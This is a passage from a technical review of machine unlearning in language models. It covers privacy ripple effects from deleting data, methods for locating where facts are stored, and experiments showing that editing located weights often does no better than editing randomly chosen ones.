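Some of these differences may reflect how fast each version forgets, since a version that forgets slowly has also had less time to lose other knowledge. Speed cannot explain all of them, because the Qwen version that learned the refusals last did not forget them, yet its answers about the TOFU authors changed much more than those of the version that learned the refusals first.

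In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model two differently worded harmful answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests. They did this in six different orders and then unlearned one of the harmful answers. In two of the orders, the other harmful answer also became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted answer did. A developer who checked only that answer would have considered all six attempts successful.

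#### What the result leaves open

The theorem covers only unlearning methods that use nothing but gradients on the forget set. It does not apply to methods that use retain data, to models whose developers prepared for unlearning during training, or to certified methods that rely on stronger assumptions or fuller access. The usual unlearning objective includes a retain term, so the theorem does not cover many methods in use. Yu and colleagues respond that difficult unlearning tasks may require a retain set nearly as large as all the retained data, which would remove much of the saving in compute over retraining.

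Yu and colleagues also did not compare the unlearned models with retrained ones, so their results show that the models diverge but not how far each is from its target. Still, a developer who has only the finished model and the forget set has no good way to decide when to stop unlearning.

### Removing one person's data can expose another's

So far, the retrained model has served as the ideal result. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that even retraining can create new privacy problems.

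In one experiment, researchers inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on that text. They gave the model 25,000 prompts taken from web pages and recorded which of the inserted addresses it produced. They then deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again, and repeated the same prompts. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

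Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. The new ones had already been unusually probable under the first model, which suggests it had nearly memorised them. In the same way, deleting the woman's number could make a model more likely to reveal a colleague's.

Borkar and colleagues checked whether chance explained the result by training five more models on the unchanged data, with the same starting weights and data order. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses. But the five extra models differed only because of small hardware effects, whereas deleting addresses also shifts the text around them into different training blocks. A comparison with reshuffled data would show more clearly whether the missing addresses themselves caused the difference.

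Adding training data also affected how many of the existing addresses a model output. The team trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, and counted how many addresses from the smaller sets each model output. With random sampling, the model trained on more addresses output more of the earlier ones in 41 of 45 comparisons. The largest increase was about 7.5-fold.

Sometimes a model began to produce an address long after training on it. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases and repeated the training between the checkpoints without any text that contained the names in those addresses. After this retraining, only 10 of the 177 addresses appeared. Later text with the same names had apparently led the model to produce addresses it had already learned.

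An audit run immediately after the model trains on the staff page could therefore find nothing, but training on a later page about someone with a similar name could still make the woman's details extractable. The experiments covered only email addresses and did not test whether unlearning methods that avoid retraining have the same effect. Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy checks cover all the data a model has ever trained on, including data that earlier checks found to be safe.

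## How layers, neurons and weights are picked out for editing

To locate the woman's phone number in the model, a developer first has to decide what counts as its location. It could be the components the model uses to recall the number, the weights that training changed to store it, or the weights a developer could change to remove it. These can be different parts of the network.

Suppose the score for the correct digits after her name is

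score = p × q + r

The weight p is in an attention head that copies people's names to the position where the digits begin. The weight q is in a value vector that makes her digits more likely, and r is in an unrelated part of the model. Before training on the staff page, p = 1 and q = r = 0. Training raises q to 2, so the score rises from 0 to 2.

Recall depends on both p and q, because setting either to 0 returns the score to 0. Training stored her number only in q. Although a developer could stop the model from giving out the number by changing any of the three weights, only resetting q removes it. Setting r to −2 cancels the number but leaves it in q. Setting p to 0 would also block everyone else's number, and further training on those numbers could raise p again and bring hers back.

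In a real model, the weights that training changed may not be the right ones to edit, since many of the changes concern the staff page's layout or other people. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, similarly distinguishes components that are causally involved in an answer from places where an edit can change what the model stores.

The main methods all start from the trained model and measure which components take part in recall, or how sensitive the output is to changes in the weights. None directly measures what training on a particular page changed in the model.

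| Method | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | How far the answer recovers when one internal state returns to normal | Hidden state at one layer and token |
| Activation scoring | How much a neuron adds to its layer's output | Neuron |
| Integrated gradients | How a neuron's activation affects the answer's probability | Neuron |
| Learned masks | Which few neurons are enough to produce the answer | Neuron |
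| MemFlex | Whether forget and retain data pull the weights in different directions | Module, such as a weight matrix |
| WAGLE | How the forget loss responds to a change in a weight | Single weight |
| CLUE | Which connections the forget and retain answers need | Block or matrix |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which directions are active on the forget text | Direction in the hidden state |

### Causal tracing

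Causal tracing is a method for finding the hidden states that carry an answer through the network. In the example below, which uses invented probabilities, the woman is called Anna, the prompt is "Anna's phone number is 555-", and the next digit is 0.

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at every layer and token. The probability of 0 is 0.9.
2. Add random noise to the input vector for "Anna" and run the model again. Without the name, the probability falls to 0.1.
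3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the state at one layer and token with the saved one. If the probability rises to 0.6, the effect of that state is 0.5.

For a state h at token t and layer l, and the correct answer a,

effect(t, l) = p(a | noisy input, h(t, l) restored) − p(a | noisy input)

The tester repeats the third step for every layer and token, and averages the results over several noise samples. An 8-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 256 restored runs per noise sample. To see which kind of block matters, the tester can restore the output of one attention or feed-forward block instead of the whole state. According to *Where Identity Lives*, such analyses have pointed to feed-forward blocks, especially in the middle layers, as important for recalling facts.

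A large effect shows that a state carries enough information to bring the answer back, but the weights in that layer may not store the answer. Restoring the state for "Anna" in the lowest layer mostly undoes the noise, so it can have a large effect even if the number is stored in a much higher layer. The size of the effect also depends on how the tester corrupts the name.

Editing methods often choose layers by the general pattern rather than by tracing each fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit, which descends from two editing methods that use causal tracing to choose layers. They followed earlier advice to edit the early and middle layers instead of running the tracing themselves. This advice applies to facts in general, so following it would mean editing the same layers for Anna's number as for the capital of Canada.

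### Scoring individual neurons

The simplest neuron score uses only activations. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, multiply the size of each neuron's activation mᵢ by the length of its value vector vᵢ and average over the tokens of the answer:

Aᵢ = average of |mᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖

This takes one run of the model and measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but not whether the addition makes the right digits more likely. A neuron that is active for every phone number could therefore score as high as one that matters only for Anna's.

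*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) ranks neurons by how much their average activation varies across forget examples, so a neuron that responds equally strongly to all of them gets a low score. The paper acknowledges that this ranking does not make the intervention specific to the forget set. Small added networks provide that specificity by learning to turn the selected neurons down for forget prompts and leave them unchanged for others. The model's own weights do not change, so the method affects recall but leaves the stored knowledge in place.

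A more direct test is to switch a neuron off and measure how much the loss on the answer rises. This takes one run per neuron, so testing every neuron in GPT2-XL takes 307,200 runs.

Integrated gradients estimate the effect from slopes. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, raise a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value mᵢ in K equal steps. At each step they compute how fast the answer's probability responds to a further small increase. In terms of the log-probability of the answer y to a prompt x, the score is

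IGᵢ = (mᵢ / K) · Σⱼ ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂mᵢ, with the slope taken at activation (j/K)mᵢ, for j = 1 to K

They add up the scores over all forget examples. (*SIMU* prints the formula with the loss, −log p, in place of log p. Taken literally, that would give the highest scores to neurons that make the answer less likely, so it is probably a slip in the notation.)

The steps matter because the slope at the normal activation alone can miss a neuron's contribution. Suppose the probability of the right digit rises as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. If the normal activation is 2, the slope there is zero, even though the model would no longer predict the right digit with the neuron switched off. The steps below 1 capture this contribution because the slope there is positive.

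With many steps, scaling one neuron on its own gives a score that approaches the effect of switching it off, so it saves no computation over switching the neuron off directly. Chang, Thomason and Jia scale all the neurons in a layer together, which saves computation because one series of steps scores the whole layer.

Agarwal and colleagues select every neuron whose score exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest score in its layer. This rule selects at least one neuron from every layer whose top score is positive, even if the layer plays almost no part in recalling the answer.

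All these scores treat neurons one at a time, which fails when the model has a spare. If either of two neurons is enough to produce Anna's number, switching off one changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. Learned masks avoid this problem by considering many neurons at once. The weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a multiplier for each neuron to minimise

loss on the memorised text + λ · (sum of the multipliers' sizes)

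The second term pushes the multipliers towards zero, so they stay high only for neurons that help reproduce the text. Chang, Thomason and Jia adapted two versions, Slimming and Hard Concrete, from network pruning, a technique for shrinking models. Slimming uses the multipliers directly. Hard Concrete pushes each multiplier towards 0 or 1, which better matches the final choice to keep a neuron or switch it off.

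### Comparing forget and retain gradients

The neuron scores above use only the text to be forgotten. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MemFlex, which also uses retain data, to separate private facts about a person, such as an address, from public ones, such as the books an author wrote.

MemFlex replaces the answer to each forget question with a random one and computes the gradient of the loss. It does this five times and averages the results into a gradient G_F, which shows how the weights would have to change for the model to give other answers. The same procedure on retain questions gives G_R. For each module of the network, MemFlex then computes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

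cos(G_F, G_R) = (G_F · G_R) / (‖G_F‖ ‖G_R‖)

MemFlex selects a module if the cosine between G_F and G_R is below one threshold and the average size of the entries in G_F is above another. Suppose a module has two weights, with G_F = (3, 0) and G_R = (0, 1). The cosine is 0, so forgetting changes a weight that the retain data does not depend on, and MemFlex can select the module. If G_R were (2, 0), the cosine would be 1, and MemFlex would leave the module alone. But a module can contain millions of weights, and a single cosine can't identify which entries of G_F and G_R differ.

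Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score every weight separately. They consider what would happen to the forget loss if weight θᵢ grew by a small fraction μ and the model then readjusted to keep the retain loss as low as possible. The growth itself changes the weight by μθᵢ. Working out the readjustment exactly would require the inverse Hessian of the retain loss, so they assume that this loss curves equally, by an amount γ, along every weight. The readjustment is then −μg_R,i/γ, where g_R,i is the slope of the retain loss. Multiplying the total change by the slope of the forget loss, g_F,i, and dropping the constant μ gives

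Sᵢ = θᵢ · g_F,i − (1/γ) · g_R,i · g_F,i

The first term is a standard pruning score for how much the forget loss depends on the weight. The second term incorporates the retain data. WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of Sᵢ, and only the top-ranked ones can change.

What the score measures depends largely on γ. Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and WMDP, so the retain term outweighs the other term unless the retain slope is smaller than a millionth of the weight. The top-ranked weights are then mostly those that strongly affect both losses. For the Harry Potter books they set γ to 10⁴, which makes the retain term tiny and leaves little more than the pruning score. MemFlex and WAGLE can also give opposite results. If the forget and retain gradients in a weight matrix are large and parallel, MemFlex avoids that matrix, while WAGLE with a small γ ranks it highly.

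### Separating forget circuits from retain circuits

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on one task. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then uses logic to decide which components to edit.

They first classify how the inputs to each component combine. In an AND connection, the component works only if all its inputs do, while in an OR connection any one input is enough. They then translate each circuit into a logical formula in which every component is either 1 (keep) or 0 (edit). With Φ_F and Φ_R for the two formulas, a solver looks for values that satisfy

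Φ_F and Φ_R and (forget output = 0) and (retain output = 1)

Suppose the model needs components A and B to produce Anna's number, and B and C to produce a colleague's. Keeping the colleague's number requires B = 1 and C = 1, so removing Anna's requires A = 0. This makes A a forget component, which the developer can edit without considering the retain data. If Anna's number depended on B alone, B would have to be 0 to remove her number and 1 to keep the colleague's. CLUE labels such a component a conflict and trains it on the forget and retain losses together.

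Components in a transformer add their outputs to a running total, so many connections between them are neither AND nor OR. CLUE treats these additive connections as OR in the forget circuit and AND in the retain circuit. It therefore requires removing every contributor to the forgotten answer and keeping every contributor to the retained answer. In a purely additive network, the solver would only list the components that the two circuits share.

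Which components count as forget components depends heavily on the retain set. With WMDP's computer-security questions as the forget set, 15.7% of components were forget components when the retain task was working out what a pronoun refers to. When the retain task was instead judging whether a text is positive or negative, only 3.7% were forget components and 44% were conflicts.

CLUE also selects larger units than the neuron-scoring methods do. The 2025 preprint calls these units neurons but defines them as components such as feed-forward blocks and the matrices of an attention head. The conference version by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calls them nodes. In the preprint's experiments, CLUE changed 55–58% of the model's parameters and WAGLE changed about 90%, so methods described as localised can still change most of the network.

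### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with most of the aⱼ equal to zero

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a feature's direction and aⱼ is its strength. The method suits knowledge that is spread over many neurons but lies along one direction, which can happen because a neuron need not stand for a single concept. To localise a topic, a researcher runs the model on forget and retain text and selects the features much stronger on the forget text. The researcher then sets their strengths to zero while the model runs to test whether they affect the answer.

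The selected feature is a direction in the hidden state, and many weights in earlier layers may contribute to it. Removing the knowledge from the weights therefore takes another step, such as training the model until the feature no longer appears. The features also depend on how many the autoencoder has and how strongly its training pushes their values to zero, so two autoencoders trained on the same model can divide up its knowledge differently.

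### Finding planted neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia tested whether localisation methods find the right neurons by creating models in which they knew which neurons stored a given sentence. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, which were too recent for the models to have seen. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used each method to select the most important neurons in every layer, and scored it by the share of trained neurons among them.

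Their other benchmark used text that the models had memorised during ordinary training, including quotations, software licences and a journalist's contact details. Nobody knows where a model stores such text, so they tested each method by switching off the neurons it selected. If the selection was good, this should make the model forget the target text but keep the other memorised texts. They measured the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly, which started close to 100%.

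The table shows results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9B. In the planted test, 0.1% of neurons held the sentence. The deletion test switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | Planted neurons found, naming 0.1% | Planted neurons found, naming 0.5% | Accuracy lost on target text (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
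| Slimming | 48.5% | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation scoring | 34.0% | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every method did far better than chance, and the learned masks did best, but even they selected many wrong neurons. When Hard Concrete selected exactly as many neurons as the researchers had planted, more than half were wrong. Selecting five times as many found 82% of the planted neurons, but only about one in six of those selected was planted. Editing all of them would therefore mostly change neurons unrelated to the sentence.

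The task was harder when the sentence was spread over more neurons. When it was planted in 1% of GPT2-XL's neurons and each method selected 1%, Hard Concrete found 29.7% of the planted neurons and integrated gradients found 4.3%. Some of the misses may not be errors. Chang, Thomason and Jia point out that a model might not need all the vectors they trained, so some "planted" neurons may store little of the sentence.

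They conclude that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order. That holds for the learned masks, but in both Pythia models, activation scoring found more of the neurons than integrated gradients did when text was planted in 0.1% of them, and did worse in the deletion test. The rankings may differ because planting fixes where training stored the text, while the deletion test switches neurons off to show which ones the model uses to recall it.

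The deletion test showed a trade-off between forgetting the target and sparing other text. Hard Concrete removed the most of the target but also did the most damage to other memorised texts. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address harmed other addresses. Either the method picked neurons too broadly or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, but the experiment doesn't show which.

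Chang, Thomason and Jia also tested whether a memorised text is stored in one layer. They used integrated gradients to choose neurons in GPT2-XL, then switched off the same number either in a single layer or across 47 layers. Spreading them out erased more of the target text than switching off neurons in any single layer except one of the lowest, where the damage extended to all the memorised texts. A method that looks for one best layer would therefore miss much of what a model uses to recite a text.

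### Why one method cannot check another

Without planted neurons, researchers might treat the neurons found by a trusted attribution method as the true location and score other methods against them. Boglioni and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the score measures only agreement with the trusted method. Two methods that favour neurons with large activations will tend to agree on where Anna's number is, even if training stored it in neurons with small activations.

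The same problem arises when researchers use a method to measure its own success. After unlearning with CLUE, Chen and colleagues ran its localisation step again. With a test of logical operations as the retain set and computer security as the forget set, the share of conflict components had fallen from 44% to 16%, and the share of forget components had risen from 4% to 19%. They conclude that unlearning made the forget and retain circuits more distinct. But both measurements come from the procedure that chose the components to edit, so errors in its classification could affect both.

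Switching components off provides a partly independent check on attribution scores, because the model's output does not depend on those scores, but it tests only recall, not storage. Successful unlearning does not show where an answer is stored either, because an edit can suppress the answer from a place where the model never stored it, as happened with the weight r in the example.

### Planted weights in newer models

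In 2024 few researchers had worked on localisation for unlearning. Jia and colleagues reviewed the work that October and cited two earlier attempts, one based on gradients and the other on feed-forward neurons. Another method, MemFlex, had appeared in July. SIMU, CLUE and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* followed over the next two years, and researchers extended localisation to new settings. *Where Identity Lives* combines causal tracing with transplanting weights to locate people's identities in image-and-text models, and *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) handles removal requests that arrive one after another.

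*LACUNA*, from July 2026, added a larger planted test. Boglioni and colleagues trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the details of 1,200 invented people, including phone numbers and email addresses. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, none of which were in the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in during training, could change all the weights. The 2023 planted test trained on one sentence at a time, without any ordinary text.

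They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked whether the changes fell on the planted weights. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, which does no localisation, scored 0.515. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which do localise, scored slightly lower. These scores use the most favourable of several ways to measure editing for each method. A method given the true locations scored 0.915, so the measure can detect precise editing.

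The test disadvantages methods that choose whole modules or layers. The planted weights are scattered at random, so almost every matrix contains some, and no choice of matrices can separate them from the rest. However, precision was no better when Boglioni and colleagues measured it within the components that MemFlex and AlphaEdit can edit. They did not test learned masks, which performed best in 2023.

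Ordinary training does not confine a person's details to a random 5% of the weights, so a method could do badly at locating planted details and better at locating naturally learned ones, or the reverse. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in a very localised way. If training spread Anna's number thinly over most of the network, there would be no small set of weights for any localisation method to find.

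## Whether editing the located weights improves unlearning

To remove Anna's phone number, a developer could apply a method such as NPO to every weight in the model. Localised unlearning uses the same loss L but adds a mask, which gives each weight θᵢ a value mᵢ of 1 if the weight may change and 0 if it may not:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ

The case for adding the mask has four premises:

1. A limited set of weights holds the knowledge.
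2. A localisation method can find that set.
3. Changing only that set removes the knowledge.
4. Changing only that set spares everything else.

Papers that propose localised methods often assume some of these. Tian and Zhou base *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* on the idea that harmful knowledge sits mainly in a few attention heads, which they infer from research on knowledge editing. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) give the usual reason to expect fewer side effects, which is that changing fewer weights is less likely to damage the model.

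But that reason applies to any small set of weights. A mask that selects a tenth of the weights at random also leaves the other nine-tenths unchanged. To show that the location matters, an experiment has to compare the located weights with a random set of the same size, using the same loss.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing finds a good place to change a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

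They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the value vectors of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on average causal tracing results. Hase and colleagues tried nine layers between 1 and 28 and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

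Causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits to a layer generally did not work better on facts with larger tracing effects there. At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

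This test is weak because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including fact erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer and so comes closest to unlearning. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much of it for tracing to explain, but tracing explained at most a further 3.2%.

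Their proposed explanation is that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough change at layer 6 can override a fact that comes mainly from layer 18. On this view, causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact during recall, but not necessarily where an edit would be effective.

The experiment is good evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer for each fact. It does not show that facts have no location, or that an edit in another layer removes them. Hase and colleagues judged the edits by the model's answers, which can be the same whether a fact is gone or another layer overrides it.

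### Editing the layers that look up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that causal tracing fails because it measures only the final answer. In their account, early feed-forward blocks look up a fact and add it to the hidden state, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the answer tend to select the later ones. Editing those leaves the fact in the hidden state, so a differently worded question may still elicit it.

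They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an athlete's sport from the hidden state at a given layer. The probe's accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they selected the feed-forward blocks in those layers.

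A probe needs a small set of possible answers, so for more varied facts the team first found the components that directly affect the answer, then selected the feed-forward blocks that most influence it through those components.

One experiment trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport when asked in the original wording and on multiple-choice questions with four sports as options. MMLU is a test of general knowledge. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained the same number of weights.

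| Components that could change | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing) | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| All components | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |

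Editing the lookup layers clearly worked better than editing the components that causal tracing selected, but the comparison with ordinary unlearning is less clear. A model that had never learned these facts would guess right about a quarter of the time, and the models whose feed-forward blocks or components could all change came closer to that than the lookup version did. The lookup version's accuracy was 0.110, so it seems to avoid the right answer, which suggests that it still holds some information about it. It scored less than 2 percentage points higher on MMLU than the model in which everything could change.

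The random selection is not a useful control in this experiment because it barely made the models forget. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for causal tracing and reused it for the random components.

The best evidence for editing the lookup layers comes from a second task, in which the team replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. Wherever the edits were made, the models learned to give the new answers to questions in the original wording. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in their lookup layers chose the new answer with over 40% higher accuracy than all the others, so in this task the location affected how well a change carried over to another type of question.

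To test whether the forgotten facts would resurface, the team retrained these models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the components chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%. But according to the paper's appendix, editing random components, random feed-forward blocks or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers. On the more varied facts, models recovered no more than 7% regardless of which components were edited, so the test could not distinguish between the selections.

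Probing gave similar results. After edits based on output tracing, a probe could still predict the true sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Probes recovered the least information on average after the lookup edits, though in Gemma-2-9B, editing random feed-forward blocks worked about as well.

These results show that editing a poorly chosen location can make unlearning worse than using no localization. They are much weaker evidence that a good location makes unlearned facts less likely to resurface. The model also uses the lookup layers for all the athletes, so selecting those layers does not separate one person's facts from another's. A developer who wanted to remove only Anna's number would still have to find the relevant weights within them.

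### Selected value vectors against random ones

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* compared located weights with a random set. Lee and colleagues trained two models on TOFU's invented authors, then used NPO to remove 10% of those authors. In each run, they let only 10% of the value vectors change, choosing them with activation scoring, WAGLE or MemFlex, or at random.

The table shows the area under the trade-off curve between forgetting and retention, where higher is better. It also shows forget quality at the point where general utility has fallen to 95% of its original level. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, and the best possible score is 0. Before unlearning, it was −20.4 for the Llama model and −21.1 for OLMo2.

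| Value vectors | Area, Llama 3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B | Forget quality, Llama 3.1-8B | Forget quality, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.9 | −14.1 |
| Activation scoring | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.8 | −14.4 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.6 | −15.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −16.0 | −16.5 |

The random choice had the best score in every column, but some margins were tiny. In the Llama model, for example, the area for WAGLE was only 0.004 below the random average, and the random runs varied by about 0.005. None of the four came close to matching a retrained model at that level of utility.

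The test was not entirely fair to WAGLE and MemFlex, because Lee and colleagues adapted both to score value vectors instead of their usual units. In follow-up tests on the Llama model, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection when only 5% of the vectors could change (0.526 vs. 0.521) and when RMU replaced NPO (0.498 vs. 0.493), but its forget quality was worse in both cases.

The team also ran WAGLE in its original form, which lets 80% of the weights change. The area was 0.532, compared with 0.536 for a random 80%. But any two such selections share at least three-quarters of their weights, so this comparison could hardly have shown a large difference.

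Editing located vectors could work less well than editing randomly chosen ones for two reasons. The localised methods may select the wrong vectors, which would fit the poor results of localisation methods in tests with planted neurons. Or the right vectors may be no better to edit than any others.

### Editing planted value vectors

To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the right vectors in advance:

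1. They trained a model on the retain set, with every weight free to change. This served as the retrained model.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors as the planted region and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
3. They chose another random 10% from outside the planted region.
4. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing only the planted region and once by changing only the other region.

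They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning losses. Besides NPO and RMU, they used WGA, a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". The table gives the area under the trade-off curve.

| Loss | Llama, planted region | Llama, other region | OLMo2, planted region | OLMo2, other region |
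|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. On forget quality, it did better in five of eight. The smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.31, so none of the differences was close to statistical significance. Results were similar on a set of invented personal records that included phone numbers and email addresses, with areas of 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 for the other (p = 0.44).

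There may be a small benefit that five seeds were too few to detect. But if the argument for localised unlearning is correct, the benefit should have been substantial, because the planted region in this experiment contained everything the model had learned from the forget set.

The design also guaranteed that a perfect edit existed. Only the planted vectors changed during training on the forget set, so restoring their earlier values would have recreated the retrained model exactly. Training with the unlearning losses did not restore those values. The losses are computed from the model's outputs, or from one hidden state for RMU, and many different weight changes can satisfy them.

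Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target, training each region to bring the output of every feed-forward block close to the corresponding output in the retrained model. Training the other region achieved this about as well as training the planted one. They conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of weights.

### Masks in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has produced a similar result for SalUn, a popular method that selects the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used SalUn to make a classifier forget one class of pictures. They then repeated the process with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the loss, learning rate and amount of training the same.

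All three versions left the same amount of information about the forgotten class in the hidden states, within statistical error. On the simpler of two datasets, the class was about 52 percentage points easier to recover from them than from a retrained model. Even without a mask, about 92% of the forget gradient's squared norm was in the last layers, so all three versions mainly changed the same part of the network. The masks for different classes also overlapped heavily.

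Torkzadehmahani and colleagues earlier reported that better localisation did help in image classifiers. Their method resets the weights that seem most critical to the forget examples and then retrains them. On three datasets, it did better than SalUn and methods that change every weight. They judged success by the classifier's outputs, while Habbati and colleagues examined its hidden states, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

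### A reason to edit few weights wherever they are

Editing a small set of weights may help even if the set is arbitrary. Developers often compress a finished model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 with four bits per weight). Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu reported in May 2026 that this rounding can reverse unlearning, because the changes to individual weights were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gaps between allowed values.

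Suppose compression rounds weights to values 0.1 apart, and unlearning changes a weight by 0.001. The old and new values will usually round to the same number, so compression undoes the change. If a method achieves the same forgetting by changing fewer weights, it may have to change each one by more, and a larger share of the changes would then remain after compression.

This is an argument for concentrating the edit, and it would apply equally to a random set of weights. Better survival under compression than ordinary unlearning is therefore not evidence that a localised method edits the right weights.

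### Editing planted weights in LACUNA

The most encouraging results for localised unlearning come from LACUNA, the 2026 test with planted personal details. Boglioni and colleagues gave an oracle, OracleGrad, the true locations and let it change only those weights. Its precision is therefore high (0.915, where 0.5 is chance), and the more important question is whether it unlearns better than existing methods, which hit the planted weights hardly more often than chance. OracleGrad uses Gradient Difference, a simple loss that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It could change 15% of the eligible weights, the combined share of the three groups of people in the forget set.

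#### Side effects

In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of personal detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5 points. In the 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered the score by up to 2.9 points and OracleGrad by up to 1.2.

Precision doesn't seem to explain the large gap. MemFlex's precision in the 7-billion-parameter model was only 0.5, which is chance level, but it also lost at most 1.5 points on MMLU. It still reproduced the retained details, though it gave them a much lower probability than OracleGrad did. A method can thus protect general knowledge without changing the right weights.

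The test also leaves out the hardest case for sparing other knowledge, where the forget and retain sets contain the same type of detail. Some methods performed badly in that case, so the two sets always contain different types, such as email addresses in one and driver's licence numbers in the other. The results therefore do not show whether even the oracle could remove Anna's phone number and leave a colleague's intact.

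#### Resurfacing

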